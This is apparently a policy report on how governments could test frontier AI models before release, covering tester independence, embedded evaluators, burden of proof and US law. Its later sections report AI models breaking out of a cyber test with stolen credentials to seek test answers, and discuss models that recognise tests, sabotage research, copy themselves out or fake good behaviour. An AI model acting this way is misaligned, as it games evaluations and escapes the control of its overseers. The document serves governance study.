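The House Transportation Committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, and that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about problems and failed to report them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of employees in this role said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing made MCAS more powerful during flight testing without sending the FAA documents describing the change. An FAA office of just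 over 40 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing staff.

An AI tester could easily end up in the FAA's position, since developers also change models late and know far more about them than outsiders do. A regulator that delegates testing therefore still needs enough experts to repeat some of the tests.

### Comparing the possible testers

**A public agency** doesn't depend on developers for business. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does depend on their cooperation, because it tests under voluntary agreements and a developer can withdraw. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) concludes that CAISI is not independent of industry influence, noting that it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She gives no example of CAISI softening a result, so her argument is about its incentives. Hiring is a more definite problem.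 Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, for pay that universities cannot match. A government agency would struggle to match it too.

**Licensed auditors** can pay better salaries and expand faster when several models arrive at once. But if each developer picks its own auditor, as under the FRONTIER Act, a lenient auditor will attract more business. An auditor might also depend on one or two large clients, and would find it hard to tell such a client that its flagship model was unsafe.

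**An industry-funded body** like FINRA, which Hassabis proposes, would spread the cost so that no auditor worked for a single client. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve FINRA's rules. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, but AI has perhaps five to ten frontier developers. If five of them split the cost equally, each would provide a fifth of the budget, and the body could hardly ignore a threat to stop paying. FINRA's record is also mixed. In 2009 a committee of its board found that staff had failed to follow up on warnings about Allen Stanford, who was running a multibillion-dollar fraud through a firm that FINRA supervised.

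Nonprofits currently do much of the most thorough testing. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It is funded by other donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, nearly five times CAISI's annual budget.

METR's independence is nevertheless in dispute. Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and some evidence supports this. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, and Erickson reports that the fund directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges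 argues that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw. METR also uses large amounts of free computing from the companies and would be worse off if they withdrew it.

METR's published work is better evidence of whether it is independent than its social ties are. In May 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). A captured reviewer would have been unlikely to publish that. But METR's reviews have not yet stopped a profitable release, and METR would face much more pressure if they could.

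Even a completely independent nonprofit sees only what a developer chooses to show it. Government testers have the same problem while access is voluntary. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI institute.

A public agency with a legal right of access is probably the best body to decide whether a model may be released. It could hire nonprofits and private firms for work it lacks the staff to do, as long as it chose and paid them itself.

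### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the second half of 2026, both companies agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two reasons for this arrangement. Outsiders used to test a model's final version shortly before release, but incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which testers cannot examine by sending prompts to a model.

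In *An update on independent evaluators*, dated 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models work. According to Сизов's Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, on more limited terms.

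METR first used this kind of access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and took no payment. The staff time adds up to little more than half a year of one person's work, which supports Gyges's complaint that METR has too few staff to be a real check on a company of Anthropic's size.

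For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This right was much broader than the one it announced in October, perhaps because the work had begun under an earlier agreement. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose how heavily Anthropic had redacted the evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redaction was lighter in METR's earlier study of four developers, where METR said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

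OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks like contract work, which is useful but isn't an independent check.

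The table compares METR's October terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements. The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's terms as Mowshowitz quotes them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
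| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
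| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether a redaction was justified | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff and can ask its assessors to delay publication. Altman had promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce says it does not have this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise.

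The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit for pre-release testing. If Transluce found a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but it could not tell the public. The right to delay reports also matters, because at its recent pace OpenAI may release almost two flagship models during Apollo's four months, even without any delay to the reports. These arrangements can show whether a company's precautions are sound in general, but they cannot replace a test of each model, and neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop a release.

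### Whether officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently

The charge of political favouritism goes back to a dispute over military AI. In early March 2026, Techdirt accused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of trying to destroy Anthropic for asking that its AI not make autonomous decisions to kill. OpenAI was more accommodating. Its CEO, Sam Altman, told his staff that the government made the operational decisions and that they did not "get to weigh in" on particular strikes.

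The summer's events seem to fit the pattern. Anthropic received a binding order, without a detailed explanation, against a model already on sale, while OpenAI received a request to limit one before launch. Officials also did not restrict GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model that Sexton compared with Fable 5.

There are also innocent explanations. Officials had a specific report from Amazon about a weakness in Fable 5, and requesting a cautious launch would have been useless because the model had already launched. The two companies fared similarly, losing 19 days for Fable 5 and 13 for GPT-5.6.

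So officials did treat the companies differently, but the public evidence does not show why. The best evidence would be a record of how they handled a comparable jailbreak in an OpenAI model, or their reasons for acting against Anthropic's model, but they have published neither. The lack of explanation does harm even if nobody acted out of spite, because a developer that cannot tell what led to an order may decide it is safer to please the government on unrelated matters, such as military contracts.

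### Which safeguards would help

Random assignment and pooled funding have the best evidence, which comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (Esther Duflo and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but the true figure was 59%.

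For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

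The experiment tested all these changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved alone. AI testing also has far fewer evaluators, and the law might have to assign them separately for cybersecurity, biology and loss of control. After the financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning rating agencies, but the commission never adopted one. An AI regulator could copy all the Gujarat changes, rerunning a sample of each evaluator's tests as its version of the repeat measurements. Developers should be able to object to an evaluator for specific security reasons, but they should not have a general right of approval like OpenAI's.

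The central fund could come from a levy on covered developers in proportion to their revenue. Large companies would pay most of the cost of testing, which would ease the burden on small challengers. Congress should set the levy in law for several years at a time, because a company that can threaten the budget each year still has power over the tester.

The evidence for cooling-off periods is mixed. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit analysts inflated the ratings of companies that later hired them, in the period before they moved. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that government securities lawyers who later joined private firms had tended to enforce the law more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. A long ban on working for any AI company would also drive away the few people who can do the job. Barring testers for about a year from joining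 a company whose model they have just tested would remove the most obvious temptation and drive away far fewer people. OpenAI's programme already includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Evaluators also need the freedom to publish, with limits. Some evidence would help attackers or competitors, so a company should be able to ask for its removal. METR's right to describe what Anthropic removed lets readers discount the conclusions accordingly, but they still cannot check them. A law could require the evaluator to give the full evidence to the regulator, let the regulator decide disputed redactions, and allow publication if the regulator has not decided within a fixed number of days. The company then could not keep a finding unpublished by disputing it until the model was obsolete.

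Published criteria are the main protection against favouritism. The regulator can keep its test questions secret so that developers don't train models on them, but still publish the level of danger that triggers a restriction and give written reasons for each restriction. Anyone could then compare how it treated two companies with similar results. That comparison is impossible under the White House's current framework because the threshold is classified.

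## Acting on the result and shortening the wait

A published danger level is useful only if the regulator knows what to do when a model reaches it, comes close to it or gets unclear test results. The regulator also has to decide before the model becomes obsolete.

### The possible outcomes

A regulator can allow a release, allow it with conditions, ask for more tests or block it. It can also withdraw a closed model later. The law should require more evidence for irreversible decisions and for those that impose the greatest burdens.

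How much risk justifies a restriction is separate from how sure the regulator must be that the risk exists. If officials had to show that a model would probably cause a catastrophe, they could almost never act. But they might be able to show that it probably has a 2% chance of causing one, which is far too high if the catastrophe is large enough.

Anthropic's framework sets the line at a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" without defining "significant". Since nobody can estimate such probabilities well, lawmakers could define the danger level by abilities that testers can observe, such as taking over a well-defended company network. A reasonable scheme might then look like this:

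| Outcome | What the evidence should show | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The required tests are complete and no result reaches the danger level | Developer and tester |
| Release with conditions | A specific safeguard or limit on access brings a known danger below that level | Developer |
| More tests | A named question is still open, and a further test could answer it by a fixed date | Regulator |
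| Block | The model more likely than not reaches the danger level, and conditions would not be enough | Regulator |
| Temporary withdrawal | Credible new evidence points to a serious danger | Regulator |
| Lasting withdrawal | The same as for a block | Regulator, in court if the developer objects |

Regulators can also set a standard that no model could meet. During the Fable 5 dispute, officials reportedly wanted Anthropic to patch every jailbreak before release, a demand the Miami Herald called an effectively zero-defect standard. British testers have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have tested, so this rule would keep every capable closed model off the market. A regulator could instead ask how long a skilled team needs to find a jailbreak, and how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do.

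### Who bears the burden when results are unclear

Drug law puts the burden of proof on the company, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the same for AI. The developer knows its model best, profits from the release and can pay for more tests. If the government had to prove danger on its own, a developer could avoid being blocked by making its model hard to test. But nobody can prove that a model lacks every dangerous ability, so a regulator could hold back any model forever by continuing to ask for more experiments.

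Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade, and a testing law could split the burden in the same way. The developer would have to run the required tests and give outsiders enough time and access. The regulator would have to justify in writing any decision to block a release. If the results were unclear because the developer had restricted access, the release would be delayed until the developer lifted the restrictions. If they were unclear because the regulator had too few staff, a closed model would be released with extra monitoring.

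This is riskier for open-weight models, because a mistaken release is permanent. There is a good case for requiring their developers to show that the model stays below the danger level on a short list of threats, above all biological weapons. Developers also have a serious free-speech argument for publishing weights, so this rule would be the most vulnerable to a challenge in an American court.

### Starting the review before training ends

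The most promising way to save time is to test snapshots of the model during training. Developers already do something similar themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, allows for risk assessment during development as well as after release.

Suppose a developer will finish training a model on 1 March 2027 and could release it that day, but the regulator needs 60 days to review it. If the review begins when training ends, the model comes out on 30 April. If the review begins 45 days before training ends, on 15 January, the model comes out on 16 March.

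| | Review after training | Review begun 45 days before training ends |
|---|---|---|
| Review starts | 1 March | 15 January |
| Release | 30 April | 16 March |
| Delay | 60 days | 15 days |
| Delay as a share of OpenAI's median 66 days between flagships | 91% | 23% |
| Date on which testers report a flaw they find on day 40 | 10 April | 24 February |
| Days spent testing the finished model | 60 | 15 |

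With the early start, the developer also learns of the flaw five days before training ends and may be able to fix it as part of the remaining work. A developer that had planned two weeks of its own final checks would lose only a day.

The drawback is that testers spend three-quarters of the early review on a model nobody will use. Late training can change a model a great deal. Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains to post-training, the stage an early review is most likely to miss. The safeguards and the tools the developer plans to sell with the model may not exist in January either. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that added tools have brought out dangerous abilities, including skill at deception and hacking, and that a model may come to recognise a test and behave differently. Both problems affect late reviews too, but an early review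 gives testers less time with the final combination of model and tools.

The last 15 days would be enough to repeat the quicker tests on the finished model and try one round of jailbreaks, much as in the 14-day schedule described earlier. A study with human volunteers would take too long, so experts would have to judge how much the finished model adds to the January results. If the final scores are well above those of the last snapshot, the regulator should be able to extend the review.

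### Other ways to save time

NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, has described how a government could make staged release compulsory, with access widening as the developer learns about the model's effects. Some people then benefit from the model during the review, and defenders can repair their systems. But Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* observes that Trump's June order doesn't limit how long "trusted partners" may have exclusive access to a model, so the government and a few companies could keep it to themselves indefinitely. A law could prevent this by setting an end date for each stage and allowing only a formal block to extend it.

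Approval by default protects developers from a slow regulator. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release but would not let it block them. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the rule would constrain developers least when the agency was most overloaded. A developer could time its submission for a busy month.

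Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. The law would have to allow only one extension, or a cautious reviewer could keep renewing it, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. If the extension also ran out, a closed model could go on sale under careful monitoring.

Small updates could get a lighter check. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. But a small change in training can have a large effect on behaviour. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and some became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. The light check should therefore test how the updated model behaves, even if the developer describes the change as minor.

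Mutual recognition would spare developers from repeating tests in several countries. If Britain and the United States each spent 30 days testing a model, one after the other, the developer would wait 60 days, but accepting each other's findings would cut the wait to 30. OpenAI supports compatible rules among democracies. Khan warns that common standards also give industry a single set of rules to influence. Britain could also hardly rely on an American verdict based on a classified threshold. Joint testing is easier to arrange, because both countries can see the same evidence and still make their own decisions.

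Finally, a regulator could allow a model's release after a short screen, require the developer to watch for misuse, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. This adds almost no delay, and withdrawal can be fast. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) notes that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours of the June order. But the first sign of danger may be a successful attack. That risk might be tolerable for ordinary hacking, where defenders can learn from small incidents, but not for an engineered virus.

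### Which of these fail for open weights

Monitoring a model after release and withdrawing it if necessary cannot work for open weights, because nobody can track or recall the copies. A developer can stage the release by offering the model as a hosted service first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, but it cannot limit access once it publishes the weights.

The other designs can work if they are modified. Approval by default would turn a missed deadline into a permanent decision, so the law should exclude open-weight models from it. Under mutual recognition, the least careful country could in effect decide for all the others, because published weights cross borders in minutes. Lighter checks can cover the developer's own updates but not changes that users make. Early testing works about as well for open models as for closed ones, as long as testers also try the kind of further training a hostile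 user might attempt.

### Whether release is the wrong point to control

All these designs assume that the danger begins when the public gets the model. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this is true of toys and cars but not of powerful AI. A test just before release doesn't prevent earlier harm. Thieves could steal the unreleased model's weights, or an employee could misuse the model. Even during training, the model could pursue aims that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company.

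METR still considered such tests necessary, but it wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before their own staff use a model widely, and to improve internal security and monitoring. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, also treats internal use as a key source of risk, because companies will run their most advanced systems internally first.

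Incidents in 2026 made the argument much less hypothetical. In July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of an internal cyber test. MINT Research (2026) reports that they combined a previously unknown software flaw with stolen credentials to reach Hugging Face's production database. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) says the models were looking for answers to the test and clues about how OpenAI was grading it. OpenAI's controls were too weak to contain them, and nobody was monitoring the run.

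MacCarthy and Beier conclude that governments need to regulate development itself. They slightly overstate their case in calling the models in these incidents unreleased, since GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale by the time OpenAI disclosed the break-in. But requiring approval before release would not have prevented the break-in. The harm came from a test of dangerous abilities, and a testing law would require more of these tests. Such a law should therefore set rules for containing models during tests, and apply them to government testers too.

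Existing rules only partly cover internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026) studied the main European and American frontier laws and bills and found that ambiguous definitions could leave internal systems uncovered. New bills may leave the same gap. MINT Research describes a "kill switch" bill, reportedly prompted by the OpenAI incident, that excludes structured testing and so might not have applied to that incident.

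### Whether delay widens the gap between developers and the public

If developers can use a model during its review, every day of delay adds to their lead over everyone else. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. A further 60-day wait would have extended their head start to 102 days.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying a model's public release may do more harm than good. The post warns that a company may use a secret model to automate AI research, and that any hidden aims in that model may shape its successors. By the time a regulator tests a successor powerful enough to seize control, that successor may be able to fake good behaviour or escape. Meanwhile, outsiders would be studying weaker models and would not know how fast AI was advancing. A few people inside one company could also gain a great deal of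 power. The post recommends delaying release only if the developer also slows development and internal use.

The author is tentative and concedes that delay probably reduces the risk of human misuse in the short term. Earlier release also helps rivals, who can use the model for their own research or train on its outputs. The argument depends on AI dramatically speeding up its own development, and someone who doubts that will worry more about criminals getting the model. Still, a lawmaker who doesn't accept the whole scenario can see that a long review is less useful if the riskiest use of the model continues throughout.

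The usual reply is that outside testing can cover both internal use and release. OpenAI's blueprint would require regular independent assessments of "highly capable internal deployments", and Anthropic's proposed risk reports would cover substantially riskier internal models. A regulator could go further and require the first outside test before most of the developer's staff get access. The results would count towards the release review, so cooperating early would save the developer time.

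The White House framework reportedly limits employees' access during the review, which would also narrow the gap. Neither approach gets the model to the public sooner. AI Futures Notes argues that early access for selected outsiders loses most of the benefits of a full release, because far fewer people find out what the model can do.

### What American law allows

A president who wants to block models needs a law from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's own reading of an unclear statute. Mark and Scher have no doubt that approving AI models would count as a major question, and they find no agency with the power to do it.

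The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to demand information about AI testing, is an unlikely substitute. Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence. Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires*, a Lawfare article on voluntary vetting, notes that the act lets officials gather information from companies but does not clearly let them compel a developer to hand over a model.

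Export law gave officials a way to act against Fable 5, but their use of it may not survive in court. A company exports technology to a foreigner inside the United States only if it "releases" that technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the weights or source code, so calling this a release is a considerable stretch. Rozenshtein thought the government's theory was at least plausible but wanted Congress to create a framework with meaningful standards.

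Even with a new law, the agency could take a long time to issue its rules. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for White House review of a proposed rule, 30 to 60 for public comments and up to 90 more for a second review. That adds up to as much as 240 days, not counting drafting, and at its recent pace OpenAI would release three or four flagship models in that time. Congress could shorten or waive these steps for updates to the tests. But public comment makes it harder for companies to shape the rules in private, so a short comment period is probably better than none.

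The First Amendment's protection of speech is a less certain obstacle. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which is a government order that blocks publication. In 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers because it could not meet a strict test. According to Mark and Scher, it had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

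A licensing system is more likely to survive a court challenge if it has the safeguards Mark and Scher list: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Courts may relax these requirements for rules that don't depend on what someone wants to express. A test of whether a model can hack a network might qualify, because it concerns what the software does. A rule against giving instructions for a biological weapon looks more like a restriction on content, so the government would have to show that it was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

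All of this applies only if a model's weights are speech, a question the Supreme Court has never decided. In the 1990s, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that "code is speech". EFF now applies the same reasoning to limits on AI models. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) replies that people use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights mainly instruct a machine. Mark and Scher agree, arguing that nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one by one. By contrast, an essay in Lawfare treats language models as "pure speech" because they are models of human expression.

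A court could also base its decision on the model's outputs. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that a model's writing is speech, not conduct. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model's help, much as they protect other tools of expression. On that view, even a model with secret weights would have some protection.

I think Rozenshtein has the better argument about weights, but a lawmaker would be unwise to rely on it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building the protections into any licensing system even though the question is unsettled. Doing so has little downside, because clear standards and quick decisions would also reduce delay and favouritism.

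Court review has to be fast to be useful. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball's point that developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on the market. A court victory after a year would be nearly worthless. Judges can act sooner. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) recounts that on 26 March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, less than eight weeks after it was made. But eight weeks is most of the typical time between OpenAI's flagship releases, and R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* described the wider legal fight as still under way in June.

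Anthropic suggests letting the agency impose a temporary emergency restriction that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The government would then have to go to court quickly, and a slow judge would not leave the developer waiting indefinitely. A lawmaker could set that period at two or three weeks for a closed model. Open weights may need longer, because the developer could publish them the moment the restriction lapsed. The agency should also have to give the developer and the court its reasons, because a developer can't easily challenge an unexplained finding. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the export-control letters the Commerce Department sends to companies are normally private.
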